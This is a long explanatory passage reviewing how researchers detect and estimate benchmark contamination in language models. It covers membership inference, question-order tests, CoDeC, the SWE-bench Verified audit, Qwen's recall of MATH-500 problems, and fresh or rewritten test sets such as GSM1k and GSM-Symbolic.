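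Membership inference on single texts does much worse when the texts used in training and those left out are otherwise similar. Duan and colleagues (2024) found that such methods barely beat guessing on models trained on the Pile, and that apparent successes often came from differences in date between the two groups. One reason for the weak performance is that each text usually appears only once or a few times in pretraining, among billions of others. Results can be poor even when the groups aren't matched. In *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026), Min-K% Prob had average AUCs of only 0.56 to 0.62 on original texts, depending on their length.

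The method also tends to flag unseen text made up of common words as training data, as *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) points out. A plainly worded arithmetic problem could therefore look contaminated even if someone wrote it after the model was trained.

Shi and colleagues got better results with benchmark items they had planted. They continued training a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 27 million tokens that included 200 items from each of four benchmarks, then tested whether their method could tell these from 200 items per benchmark that they had left out. The average AUC was 0.86, but perplexity alone reached 0.84, and the model had seen the items at the very end of its training. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth lowered the AUC on one benchmark from 0.91 to 0.64. The method can detect a recent, strong exposure, which is much easier than detecting a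 leak early in pretraining.

### Testing the order of the questions

A model trained on a benchmark file may memorize the order of its questions. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) turns this into a statistical test. If the order is random and the model was not trained on the file, the model should assign the published order no higher probability than any other.

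The tester joins all the questions into one long text, computes its log probability, and repeats this for m shuffled versions. If b of the shuffled versions are more probable than the published one, the p-value is

p = (b + 1) / (m + 1)

Suppose the tester makes 99 shuffled versions and the model assigns two of them a higher probability than the published order. The published order then ranks third out of 100, so p = 3/100 = 0.03. For an unexposed model, it would rank third or higher only 3% of the time. With 99 shuffles, p cannot be lower than 0.01, so very strong evidence would require far more shuffles.

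Oren and colleagues avoid this by dividing the file into blocks of neighbouring questions, which they call shards, and shuffling only within each one. For each shard, they subtract the average log probability of the shuffled versions from that of the published order. They then use a t-test to check whether the average difference is above zero. If five shards have differences of 1.2, 0.4, −0.3, 0.9 and 0.8, the mean is 0.6 and its standard error is about 0.26, so t = 2.3 and p is about 0.04. Oren and colleagues normally used 50 shards, which can give far smaller p-values.

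One trial of the test used a model with 1.4 billion parameters and ten test sets deliberately added to its 20 billion tokens of training text. The test detected all seven test sets that appeared ten or more times, with p-values below one in ten billion, but missed all three that appeared once. In a further experiment, detection became reliable at around four copies.

They then tested five public models on eight benchmarks and found little evidence of contamination. The clearest exception was Mistral-7B on ARC-Easy, a science test, with p = 0.001. They consider this result borderline because running nearly 40 tests gives a fair chance of at least one low p-value by luck.

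This test's major strength is that its false-alarm rate is known in advance if the published order is random, but often it isn't. Oren and colleagues suspected that at least 14 of MMLU's 57 subject files had a meaningful order, for example because related questions sat next to each other. They checked for this with BioMedLM, a model trained only on biomedical papers, which could not have seen the benchmarks. They recommend that benchmark makers shuffle their items before publishing and say that they did.

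The test also fails to detect contamination by most other routes. If the questions came from separate web pages, or the developer shuffled them before fine-tuning, the model was not trained on them in their published order. A paraphrased copy may keep the order but give a much weaker signal.

### Adding examples from the same benchmark

A third method that uses token probabilities is CoDeC (Contamination Detection via Context), introduced in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2026). It relies on the fact that a model usually predicts an unfamiliar text better after reading a similar one. An example from the same benchmark provides the format and vocabulary. If the model has already trained on the benchmark, the example adds little and may even disrupt its recall of the memorised text.

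For each item x, the tester computes the average log probability of its tokens twice, once on its own and once with another item from the benchmark in front of it:

Δ(x) = log probability with the example − log probability without it

The CoDeC score is the share of items for which Δ is negative. If an item scores −2.1 alone and −2.3 after the example, Δ is −0.2 and the item counts towards the CoDeC score. Zawalski and colleagues treat a CoDeC score above 80% as a warning sign, and they found that 100 items were enough for a stable score.

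In tests on models whose training data is public, CoDeC had a reported AUC of 99.9% for separating datasets the models had seen from ones they had not. Min-K% Prob reached 78.5% on the same task. These figures are much higher than those for single texts, partly because each dataset's score combines many texts.

The comparison has the same weakness as the Wikipedia one, since all the unseen datasets were published after the models' training cut-offs. The seen datasets were parts of large training collections, while the unseen ones included recent benchmarks and news. The fine-tuning experiments are better evidence. The researchers trained four models on datasets one at a time, and the score rose above 90% each time.

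A high CoDeC score still doesn't prove that the test items leaked. After Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned a model on some MMLU questions, its CoDeC score was also high on MMLU questions it had never seen. CoDeC therefore detects training on similar questions as well as contamination, and a developer who trains only on a benchmark's official training questions could get a high score on its test questions. Unseen datasets that are very varied can also score up to 60%, because a random example from them doesn't help the model. The researchers recommend comparing several models on the same benchmark and looking for outliers.

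### Asking the model for the test

A tester who can see only a model's written answers can ask it to recite test items. A typical prompt gives the first part of a question and asks for the rest, or gives the benchmark's name and an item number. A long, exact answer is hard to explain unless the model has seen the item before, but the tester has to allow for endings that anyone could guess and for hints in the prompt.

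A refusal or a wrong answer is much weaker evidence. The model may have memorized the solution but not the wording of the question, or its developer may have trained it not to recite long texts. Different prompts can also elicit different memorized text, which is why OpenAI used a second model to search for effective prompts.

### The SWE-bench Verified audit

In *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), OpenAI warned that models trained on internet text had probably seen the benchmark's tasks. By February 2026, the best score had reached 80.9%, up only 6 points in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know what the remaining failures and the recent successes meant.

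OpenAI first noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI staff considered almost impossible. One was the Django task in which the model recalled the unstated "edit_only" parameter. That recall is unusually direct evidence that exposure helped a model pass.

OpenAI then automated the search for other cases. GPT-5 acted as the questioner and had 15 turns per task to draw information out of another model. It could see the task's number, description, reference fix and tests. The procedure had four steps:

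1. GPT-5 wrote a prompt. It could change the instructions, the question and even the opening words of the other model's reply.
2. A judging model estimated how much new detail about the task the reply contained, and rated the evidence of contamination from "none" to "strong".
3. GPT-5 used the result to choose its next approach.
4. For cases rated strong, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away. OpenAI's staff also read the examples that they published.

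OpenAI tested GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, and all three reproduced details of some tasks. It chose models that do not write out long reasoning before they answer, and it acknowledges that their abilities probably differ.

Gemini's is the strongest of the published examples because the model needed only the task's number. GPT-5.2 had a fragment of the task description saying that a login function should not query the database when there is no username. It supplied the right condition, including a check for a missing password, which the fragment did not mention. OpenAI calls this the exact fix, but the model put the new lines earlier in the function than the human programmers had.

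Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the astronomy program Astropy and the code below it. Those lines were in Astropy before the fix, which deleted them. The reply is good evidence that the model remembers Astropy's source code but weaker evidence that it had seen the fix. An agent taking the test can read the old code anyway.

A stricter check would be to question the models about tasks newer than their training data, where any apparent recall would have to come from guesses or GPT-5's hints. The nearest equivalent in the audit was SWE-bench Pro, where the same procedure found fewer and milder cases and no complete word-for-word fix. GPT-5's hints are therefore less likely to explain the results on the older benchmark.

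*Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) illustrates how hard it is to get a clear answer from matched controls. It compared how well models identified the files that needed changing in benchmark tasks and in similar public ones. In every estimate, models did better on the benchmark tasks, but the main margins of error all included zero difference. Even a clear difference would not have shown that contamination was the cause.

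#### The faulty tasks

OpenAI also checked 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, or 82 tasks:

- In 49 tasks, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions. One set of tests loaded a function called "get_annotation", so any solution that gave the function another name failed.
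- In 26 tasks, the tests checked for features that the description never requested. One human fix had repaired three separate faults, and the description covered only one of them.
- The other seven had various faults.

The faulty tasks had passed a careful review in 2024, when 93 software developers checked 1,699 tasks, with three reviewers for each, and OpenAI removed any task in which at least one reviewer found a serious problem. The 59.4% applies only to the hard tasks in the later audit, and the rate among the other 362 is probably much lower. A model that failed all 82 faulty tasks and solved everything else would score 83.6%, so a score of 80.9% left little room for legitimate improvement.

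#### What the audit leaves open

The audit is strong evidence that each of the three models had been exposed to some of the tasks. OpenAI does not give the number of tasks, so readers cannot tell from the audit whether one model was more exposed than another. OpenAI also does not estimate how many points the exposure added.

The 31 nearly impossible tasks, worth 6.2 points, do not give that estimate. GPT-5.2 may have solved some of them by guessing a conventional name, and exposure may also have helped it with ordinary tasks it would otherwise sometimes have failed. OpenAI concludes that rising scores on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure. That is plausible for the last few points, where the faulty tasks are concentrated, but the audit does not measure it.

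### Finishing Qwen's sentences

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used better controls in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, a study of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. They gave the models the beginning of each problem in several mathematics tests and let them continue. One problem in MATH-500, a selection from the MATH test set, asks how many integers n greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. Given the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the question exactly and then gave the right answer, 7.

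The table gives the share of problems that each model completed word for word after reading the first 60%.

| Test | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Minerva Math | 272 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
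| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 100 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Two comparisons together make exposure by far the best explanation for Qwen's success on the older tests. Qwen completed far more of those problems than Llama did, so easy endings can't explain its success. On the 2025 tests, which came out after Qwen2.5, its success rate fell to zero, so Qwen is not just better at guessing how math problems end.

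Showing a model more of the problem weakens the test. Given the first 80% of each LiveMathBench problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama each completed 5% of the problems, and they can only have guessed those endings.

Wu and colleagues also counted how often the continuation contained the correct answer. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the right answer 53.6% of the time and Llama 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, the figures were 2% and 1%. These results bear more directly on score inflation than recitation does, because a model that answers before it has read the whole question is probably not working the answer out. But Qwen might have solved many of the same problems without leaked answers if it had seen them in full, so 53.6% doesn't measure how much contamination raised its score.

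### Rewards from a coin toss

The leak also mattered for reinforcement learning research that used Qwen models and MATH-500. In 2025, researchers replaced the usual rewards for correct answers with random rewards. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-7B still improved by 21.4 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 points with the usual rewards. Taken at face value, this suggests that the training hardly depends on rewarding correct answers.

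The gains did not carry over to Llama or OLMo 2 models, and they largely vanished on AIME 2025. Wu and colleagues argue that random rewards had helped Qwen retrieve memorised answers. To test this, they wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems of up to 20 steps, which no model could have seen. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of these, correct rewards steadily improved its performance on the 300 they had held back. Random rewards did not reliably improve it, and reversed rewards quickly ruined it.

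One suggested explanation for why random rewards can favour memorised answers is clipping, a rule that limits how far training can change a token's probability. If the limit is a 20% relative increase, a token that starts at 50% gets no further upward push once it reaches 60%. For a token that starts at 85%, the limit would be 102%, which it can never reach. Random rewards push probabilities both up and down, but the limit stops only the less certain tokens from rising further, so tokens that are already very likely tend to gain. In a contaminated model, these often include the memorised answer.

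Chen, Li and colleagues dispute this in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025). They calculate that the effect of clipping is too small to teach a model anything useful, and they found similar gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models. Contamination alone therefore does not explain all the gains. The arithmetic problems are also an imperfect control, because they differ from MATH-500 in more than novelty. Their answers are long decimals, and Wu and colleagues had to replace the usual reward with one that credits close answers.

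Part of the improvement may have come from the format of the questions rather than from memory or mathematical ability. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models did much worse when questions came in the standard chat format, which those models had not been trained to use. Much of the apparent gain only brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B up to the score it could already get without that format. *Checking the Checkers* treats the cause as an open question. The evidence that Qwen2.5 had seen MATH-500 is much stronger than the evidence that this exposure caused the gains. Either way, researchers who tested only Qwen on MATH-500 were likely to draw conclusions about reinforcement learning that did not hold for other models or newer problems.

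#### What reinforcement learning does to the signs

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern of completed problems in Qwen3-8B. They also tracked Qwen2.5-Math-7B during training with incorrect rewards. Its perplexity rose on the full text of the MATH-500 problems but fell on the answers, as it would if the model were recalling them more easily.

This probably makes contamination harder to detect from token probabilities. Min-K% Prob and the test of question order both depend on the model assigning high probability to the benchmark's text, and this training lowered that probability while strengthening the answers. A tester who examined only the question text could conclude that the model no longer retained the benchmark, even though its answers now depended on it more. Yan and colleagues did not test those detectors, so this is an inference from their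 perplexity results.

With access to the model's weights, the researchers also identified groups of artificial neurons in the middle layers that seemed to trigger the recall of answers. Strengthening or weakening these neurons raised or lowered the model's accuracy on the contaminated tests. If this worked on other models, testers might be able to estimate score inflation by switching recall off. They would first have to show that the change does not damage the model's ability to solve the same questions without recall.

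### How often the detectors are right

Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three methods on 25 models under conditions closer to a real audit. They knew which data the models had trained on, and used each method to test whether that data included a particular part of a dataset. Of the 335 results, 201 (60%) were correct.

One of the methods was CoDeC, and the other two were forms of dataset inference, which combines weak membership signals from many texts. The tester computes several scores, such as perplexity and a version of Min-K% Prob, for each suspect text and for each text in a comparison set that the model has definitely not seen. A statistical test then checks whether the suspect texts look more familiar as a group. When no comparison set exists, post-hoc dataset inference uses another language model to write one.

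| Method | Parts of the Pile | OLMo 2 benchmarks | Medical models | Polish models | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset inference | 28 of 32 | 12 of 18 | 18 of 28 | 47 of 66 | 105 of 144 (73%) |
| Post-hoc dataset inference | 12 of 32 | 13 of 15 | – | – | 25 of 47 (53%) |
| CoDeC | 16 of 32 | 9 of 18 | 11 of 28 | 35 of 66 | 71 of 144 (49%) |

Dataset inference did well on the Pile, where the seen and unseen texts were closely matched. It did worse on OLMo 2, which was trained on GSM8K's training questions but not on those of MMLU or DROP, a reading test. The method flagged all three. The comparison sets were the benchmarks' own test questions, which may differ from the training questions in style or difficulty, and that difference probably caused the false positives on MMLU and DROP. OLMo 2 had seen the data in only 3 of the 18 cases, so always answering "not seen" would have been right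 15 times, more often than either dataset inference or CoDeC.

The post-hoc version failed because its generating model had only 2,000 texts to learn from. Its imitations were so poor that a classifier could tell them from the originals without any information from the model under test. When Zarzecki and colleagues used a generator trained on nearly all of the data, the method got 23 of the 32 Pile cases right instead of 12, but few benchmarks contain enough text to train such a generator.

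CoDeC gave high scores to both seen and unseen parts of the Pile. On OLMo 2, it flagged the unseen GSM8K test questions for two of the three model sizes but the training questions for only one. The overall result is a slightly unfair measure of CoDeC, because Zawalski and colleagues intended the method to respond to related data, and the table counts inconclusive scores as wrong. Still, it is a fair test of whether CoDeC can show that a developer trained on the test questions and not just on the official training questions.

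Zarzecki and colleagues used each method's standard settings, so careful tuning might improve the results. They also tested no model above 27 billion parameters whose training data was known. Larger models memorise more, which could make detection easier, but they often go through more post-training, which could make it harder.

### How much a test can miss

A detector that is nearly useless on one text can still work on a whole benchmark, because small differences add up. Shihab and colleagues describe how much they add up to. Let e be the difference between the average scores of seen and unseen items, divided by the standard deviation of the unseen scores. If the tester examines m items and allows a 5% false-alarm rate, the smallest leaked share that the test has an 80% chance of detecting is about

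α = 2.49 / (e · √m)

This assumes that the tester has plenty of unseen items for comparison. Suppose e is 0.3. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, that corresponds to an AUC of about 0.58, which is typical of the weaker Min-K% results. On a 500-item benchmark, α is 37%. If 10% of the items had leaked, the test would detect the leak only about one time in six, and the tester would need almost 7,000 items to detect it 80% of the time.

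The formula gives only a rough estimate of how many items a test needs. Shihab and colleagues used it to plan tests in nine experiments, and its estimate was wrong in all nine because the formula is inaccurate when it gives a small number. They got better results by simulating the whole test on items whose status they knew.

The signal also depends on the kind of leak. In another experiment, the researchers planted 200 items from SQuAD in the training data of a small model, four times each. Exact copies gave the clearest signal, followed by paraphrases and then copies with the words shuffled. Leaking only the answers seemed to give a signal too, but it disappeared when the researchers compared the model with one trained on clean text. A leaked answer key could therefore inflate a score and leave little for these methods to detect.

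### What a positive or negative result supports

A positive result is most convincing when the model reproduces long, unpredictable wording from the benchmark but not from similar items newer than its training data. Qwen2.5's results on MATH-500 meet that standard. They support the claim that the model trained on the problems in some form, but not that its developers included them deliberately or that they came from the benchmark file. A low p-value from a test of question order is evidence that the model trained on the file itself, if the published order was random. A high CoDeC score supports only the broader claim that the model trained on the benchmark or something like it.

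None of these results can be used to correct the score, because the planting experiments found that the effect of exposure varies too much. A positive result is a good reason to stop treating the score as evidence of performance on unfamiliar problems and to look for another test.

A negative result rules out only the kinds and amounts of exposure that the method would probably have caught. If Oren and colleagues' test finds nothing, the model is unlikely to have trained on many copies of the file in its published order, but it may have trained on one copy, or on every question from separate web pages. A model that cannot complete truncated questions may still have memorized their answers. Testers therefore need to run the same method on items known to have leaked and report how often it detected them. Without that figure, readers cannot tell whether the model is clean or the test was unlikely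 to detect contamination.

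## Comparing an old benchmark with a fresh copy

Researchers can estimate how many points exposure has added to a score by writing new items the same way the old ones were written, keeping them private, and testing the same models on both sets. A model that has only learned the subject should do about equally well on each, so a lower score on the new set suggests that the old score was inflated. The method needs only the model's answers, so it also works on commercial models.

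Inflation isn't the only thing that can open a gap between the scores:

old score − new score = inflation + extra difficulty of the new items + chance

The difficulty of the new items is hard to control, as an early attempt with photographs showed.

### The ImageNet replication

By 2019, researchers had tested image-recognition programs on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled images, for about a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for both by repeating the original procedures. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 images uploaded to the same photo-sharing site in a similar period and hired workers on the same crowdsourcing platform to check the labels.

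Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, while chance could explain only about one point. The obvious suspect was adaptive overfitting, since developers had tuned their models to the same test images for years. In that case the newest models should have dropped furthest, but they dropped slightly less than the older ones. On ImageNet, the results lay close to a straight line:

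new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

A model that scored 10 points higher than another on the old images therefore scored about 11 points higher on the new ones, and the ranking hardly changed.

Recht and colleagues concluded that their images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, the models regained almost exactly their original accuracy. Although the team had carefully followed a well-documented procedure, the difference in difficulty lowered every ImageNet model's accuracy by more than ten points. Comparing the gaps of several models is therefore safer than relying on a single gap, because harder items lower every model's score, while contamination varies from model to model.

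### Matching the difficulty of GSM8K

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, made a fresh copy of GSM8K, the benchmark of school mathematics problems. Their employer, Scale AI, paid about $180,000 for the new set, GSM1k. Human writers produced it without help from language models, and the researchers matched it to the original in six steps:

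1. They estimated the difficulty of each GSM8K problem from the number of operations in its solution. They then asked for new problems with the same mix of difficulties, and showed the writers three examples each time.
2. A second person solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded it if the two answers differed. After a further audit, 1,375 of 2,108 drafts remained.
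3. Models find large numbers harder, so the researchers dropped more problems until the answers were about as large as in GSM8K. This left 1,205.
4. They showed people five problems, four from GSM8K and one new, and asked them to pick out the new one. People were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.
5. They compared human solve rates. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 new ones.
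6. They tested two models whose training data was older than GSM8K, GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B. Each did about equally well on both sets.

These checks make a large mismatch unlikely but could miss a small one. The numbers of problems people solved had standard deviations of about 1. If those describe the spread among the 14 people, the comparison could easily miss a difference of up to a fifth in the solve rate. The GPT-2 check is weaker still, because the model solved less than 1% of either set, too few to tell which is harder.

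### What GSM1k found

The table shows some of the 63 models. The standard prompt includes five worked examples from GSM8K's training questions. The alternative prompt uses examples from elsewhere and asks for the answer in a different form. The gaps are calculated from unrounded scores.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Gap | Gap with alternative prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 points | 5.8 points |
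| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 points | 7.4 points |
| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | 6.3 points | 3.4 points |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 points | 2.3 points |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April 2024) | 89.7% | 89.2% | 0.5 points | 3.5 points |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 points | −1.2 points |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | −0.1 points | −1.7 points |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | −2.2 points | −0.6 points |
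| DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL | 18.7% | 21.7% | −3.1 points | 6.4 points |

An earlier version of the study reported drops of up to 13 points, but the largest in the final version is 8. At the 5% significance level, 17 models did worse on the new problems and two did better. Chance alone would produce one or two significant differences in each direction, so some of the drops are real. Microsoft's Phi models and most of the Mistral models did worse on the new set at almost every size, while the leading models of the time scored about the same on both sets.

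For a single model, the prompt can matter as much as the choice of problems. DeepSeek-Math scored 18.7% on GSM8K with the standard prompt but 76.0% with the alternative, and its gap went from −3.1 to 6.4 points. Math-Shepherd's gap is more convincing because it was about the same with both prompts.

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the models with larger gaps seemed to remember GSM8K better. They calculated each model's average log probability per character on the test questions and compared it with the gap. They report a figure of 0.36, which they call a rank correlation in one place and its square in another. The first reading fits their other statistics better. If it is right, the link is modest, because recall accounts for about an eighth of the variation in the models' ranks (0.36 squared is 0.13).

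Math-Shepherd is one of the exceptions. It has a large gap but assigns a fairly low probability to the test questions. Its developers trained it with a second model that scored each step of a solution, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this could have passed on the right reasoning without the questions themselves. Developers may also have trained on similar problems or chosen between versions of a model by their GSM8K scores, so a gap can reflect practice and selection as well as contamination. The Llemma models showed almost no gap, even though their published training data contained a few GSM8K problems.

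The leading models' small gaps don't show that they had never seen the test. Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that these models could solve the problems anyway, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and its developer is unlikely to have cleaned the training data for that model alone. High-scoring models also had little room to improve from seeing the test. If GPT-4o could solve 93% of the problems unaided, and seeing all of them in training had corrected a third of its mistakes, its score would have risen by only 2.3 points, which is close to the 2-point margin of error on its gap.

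### Copies that pass statistical tests

Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, set a stricter standard for fresh copies. They call a new test set a "retro-holdout" if four tests cannot distinguish it from the original:

- **Difficulty.** Models older than the benchmark score about the same on both sets.
- **Classification.** A small language model, trained to sort items into old and new, does no better than chance on items it has not seen.
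- **Similarity.** The items within each set resemble one another about as closely as in random mixtures of the two, according to an embedding model.
- **Human judgement.** People shown two old items and one new one cannot pick out the new one.

Haimes and colleagues tried this on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. They could not copy the whole test because its makers had used a version of GPT-3 to filter out many questions it answered correctly, and that version is no longer available. They therefore copied only the unfiltered questions in one category. They wrote each new item by hand from a randomly chosen old one, matching even the phrasing and the number of answer options. The classifier was right 53.7% of the time (chance is 50%), and people were right 31.3% of the time (chance is 33.3%).

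Haimes and colleagues tested 20 models, some of which scored as much as 16 points lower on the new questions. GPT-4 dropped by 11.1 points and GPT-3.5 by 13.1, so commercial models' scores on this benchmark seemed inflated too. One reason may be that a fact is easier to remember than a chain of arithmetic. Haimes and colleagues conclude that developers will game tests without oversight, but an accidental leak would produce the same gap.

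Passing the four tests does not prove that the sets are equally hard. For two of the three older models, the difference in scores had an uncertainty of 7 to 8 points, which could hide a mismatch nearly as large as some of the gaps. Older models are also weak, so they may score about the same on both sets even if one has harder questions. Haimes and colleagues give the example of a young child who takes two mathematics tests, one that goes up to the end of school and one that skips the last years of school but includes university questions. The child would get about the same score on both. The researchers tried to reduce this problem by giving the older models worked examples or letting them choose several answers.

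Haimes and colleagues also ran some of their tests on the 50 GSM1k problems published at the time. Their classifier could distinguish these problems from GSM8K problems slightly better than chance. This is weak evidence against GSM1k, because problems can differ in style and still be equally hard. Zhang and colleagues later said that an earlier version of their paper had printed some questions that were not in the final set, so some of the problems Haimes and colleagues tested may not belong to GSM1k.

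### What a six-point gap is worth

Suppose a model gets 90% of 1,200 old items right and 84% of 1,200 new ones. The gap is 6 points, with a standard error of about 1.4 points by the same calculation as for recency windows. If the two sets are equally hard, the old score is probably inflated by between 3.3 and 8.7 points.

If the new items are hard enough to lower an unexposed model's score by 3 points, the estimate of inflation halves to 3 points, with a range of 0.3 to 5.7, which barely excludes zero. If the new items are 3 points easier, the estimate rises to 9 points. A researcher who knows only that the difficulty differs by at most 3 points in either direction can say only that inflation is between 0.3 and 11.7 points.

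Researchers rarely know the 3 points exactly, either. Suppose they estimate it from an unexposed model that scores 60% on the old items and 57% on the new ones, a difference with a standard error of 2 points. If the two models' errors are independent, the estimated inflation is 3 points, plus or minus 4.8, so the true figure could easily be zero. The margin is smaller if both models tend to miss the same items, and testing several unexposed models would reduce it further.

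### Changing names and numbers

Rewriting old items takes less work than writing new ones, and each rewritten item can be compared with its original. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates. Each template marks the names and numbers that can vary and the conditions that must hold, such as a total dividing evenly so that the answer is a whole number. A program then filled in each template 50 times, producing 50 versions of a 100-question test.

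Most of the 25 models scored higher on the original questions than on the typical new version, and for 21 of them the original score was unusually high compared with the spread of scores on the new versions. Changing only the names affected scores less than changing the numbers. GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B had negligible drops. Llama 3 8B had fallen by more than 5 points on GSM1k with the standard prompt, so the two methods can give different results for the same model.

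Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest contamination as one explanation for the drops. The agreement among 21 models provides less evidence than 21 independent results would, because all the models took the same 100 original questions. If those questions happened to have slightly easier numbers than the templates usually generate, nearly every model would do better on them even without contamination. The researchers chose ranges close to the original numbers to reduce this risk, though.

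GSM-Symbolic also treats the variation in scores between versions of the test as a sign of fragile reasoning. Gemma 2 9B's best and worst scores were more than 12 points apart, and Phi-3.5-mini's were about 15 points apart. But a model that answers 80% of unrelated questions correctly would typically show a spread of about 18 points by chance across 50 tests of 100 questions each. Whatever its cause, the spread is a good reason not to rely on a single rewritten version.

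### Rewording questions and altering options

Larger changes to a benchmark produce larger drops in score, which are harder to interpret. GPT-4o scored 88.0% on MMLU but only 73.4% on *MMLU-CF* (2024), which was designed as a contamination-free alternative. *MMLU-CF* uses newly collected questions, rewords them, shuffles the options, and sometimes replaces an option with "None of the other choices". The last change makes a question harder even for a model that has never seen it, because the model can no longer just pick the most plausible answer. The 14.6-point drop therefore reflects new sources, harder options and different wording as well as the loss of memorized answers, so it is not an estimate of how much contamination inflated GPT-4o's MMLU score.

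Rewording alone can move scores in either direction. In *LASTINGBENCH*, Fang, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rephrase questions about long documents without changing their meaning. On one benchmark, 2WikiMQA, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 83% to 50%, but Phi-4's rose from 63% to 80% and Claude 3 Haiku's from 60% to 70%. Losing memorised answers cannot explain a rise. If wording can raise a score by 17 points, it could also account for part of a drop.

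Fang and colleagues then rewrote the documents themselves to change the right answer, for example from Dubai to Mars. Most models did worse. This change stops a model from answering correctly from memory, but it also requires the model to follow a document that contradicts what it learned in training. The researchers also count correct answers given without the document as leakage. GPT-4o answered 41% of the HotpotQA questions correctly this way, but many of those questions are about facts it could have learned from an encyclopedia.

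#### Separating memory from difficulty

A controlled experiment can separate these causes. In *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination*, Sun, Zhan and Gales (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on half of MMLU-Pro and kept the other half unseen. They had GPT-4o paraphrase the questions, and they shuffled the answer options. For comparison, they trained a clean model without the leaked half.

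| Model and questions | Original | Paraphrased | Paraphrased and shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model, leaked half | 43.4% | – | – |
| Contaminated model, leaked half | 60.6% | 58.1% | 51.8% |
| Contaminated model, unseen half | 42.2% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

The leak had added 17.2 points. Paraphrasing and shuffling together lowered the score on the leaked half by 8.8 points but on the unseen half by only 0.7, so the rewritten questions were hardly any harder, and about 8 points of the drop came from disrupted memory. Another 8 points of inflation remained. A tester who treated the drop as the whole inflation would have found only half of it, or about a seventh with paraphrasing alone.

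Comparing rewritten items with their originals can thus overstate inflation when the changes add difficulty, and understate it when memory survives the changes. It does reduce the effect of chance. Suppose that in the 90% and 84% example, the new items are rewritten versions of the old ones. The model gets 100 items right only in the original wording and 28 right only in the new wording. The standard error depends mainly on those 128 items:

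√(128 − 72² / 1,200) / 1,200 ≈ 0.9 points

Here 72 is 100 minus 28. Pairing reduces the margin of error from 2.7 points to 1.8, but it does not correct for harder wording.

### Do rewriting strategies work?

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, tested 20 ways of rewriting a benchmark. They started with ten models of 3 to 34 billion parameters that had passed three contamination checks on five benchmarks. They then fine-tuned each model on each benchmark, either for one pass with 20,000 ordinary examples mixed in or for three passes on the benchmark alone.

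They argue that average accuracy is not enough to judge a strategy. If a clean model gets 60 of 100 questions right before and after rewriting, but only 40 of them are the same questions, the average is unchanged although 40 individual results have flipped. They therefore compare results question by question, with two measures:

- **Fidelity** is the share of questions on which the clean model gets the same result, right or wrong, before and after rewriting. In the example it is 60%.
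- **Resistance** is the share of rewritten questions on which the clean and contaminated models get the same result.

Leaving the benchmark unchanged gives 100% fidelity, and replacing it with an unrelated test could give high resistance, so a useful strategy needs both high fidelity and high resistance. The table shows some averages for MMLU after the milder contamination.

| Change to the questions | Fidelity | Resistance |
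|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 88.2% |
| Synonyms | 93.5% | 88.8% |
| Typing errors | 92.7% | 88.3% |
| Options reordered | 81.4% | 89.1% |
| Translation into Chinese | 76.1% | 88.0% |
| Six changes combined | 68.6% | 90.1% |
| New questions that require analysis | 66.6% | 97.0% |

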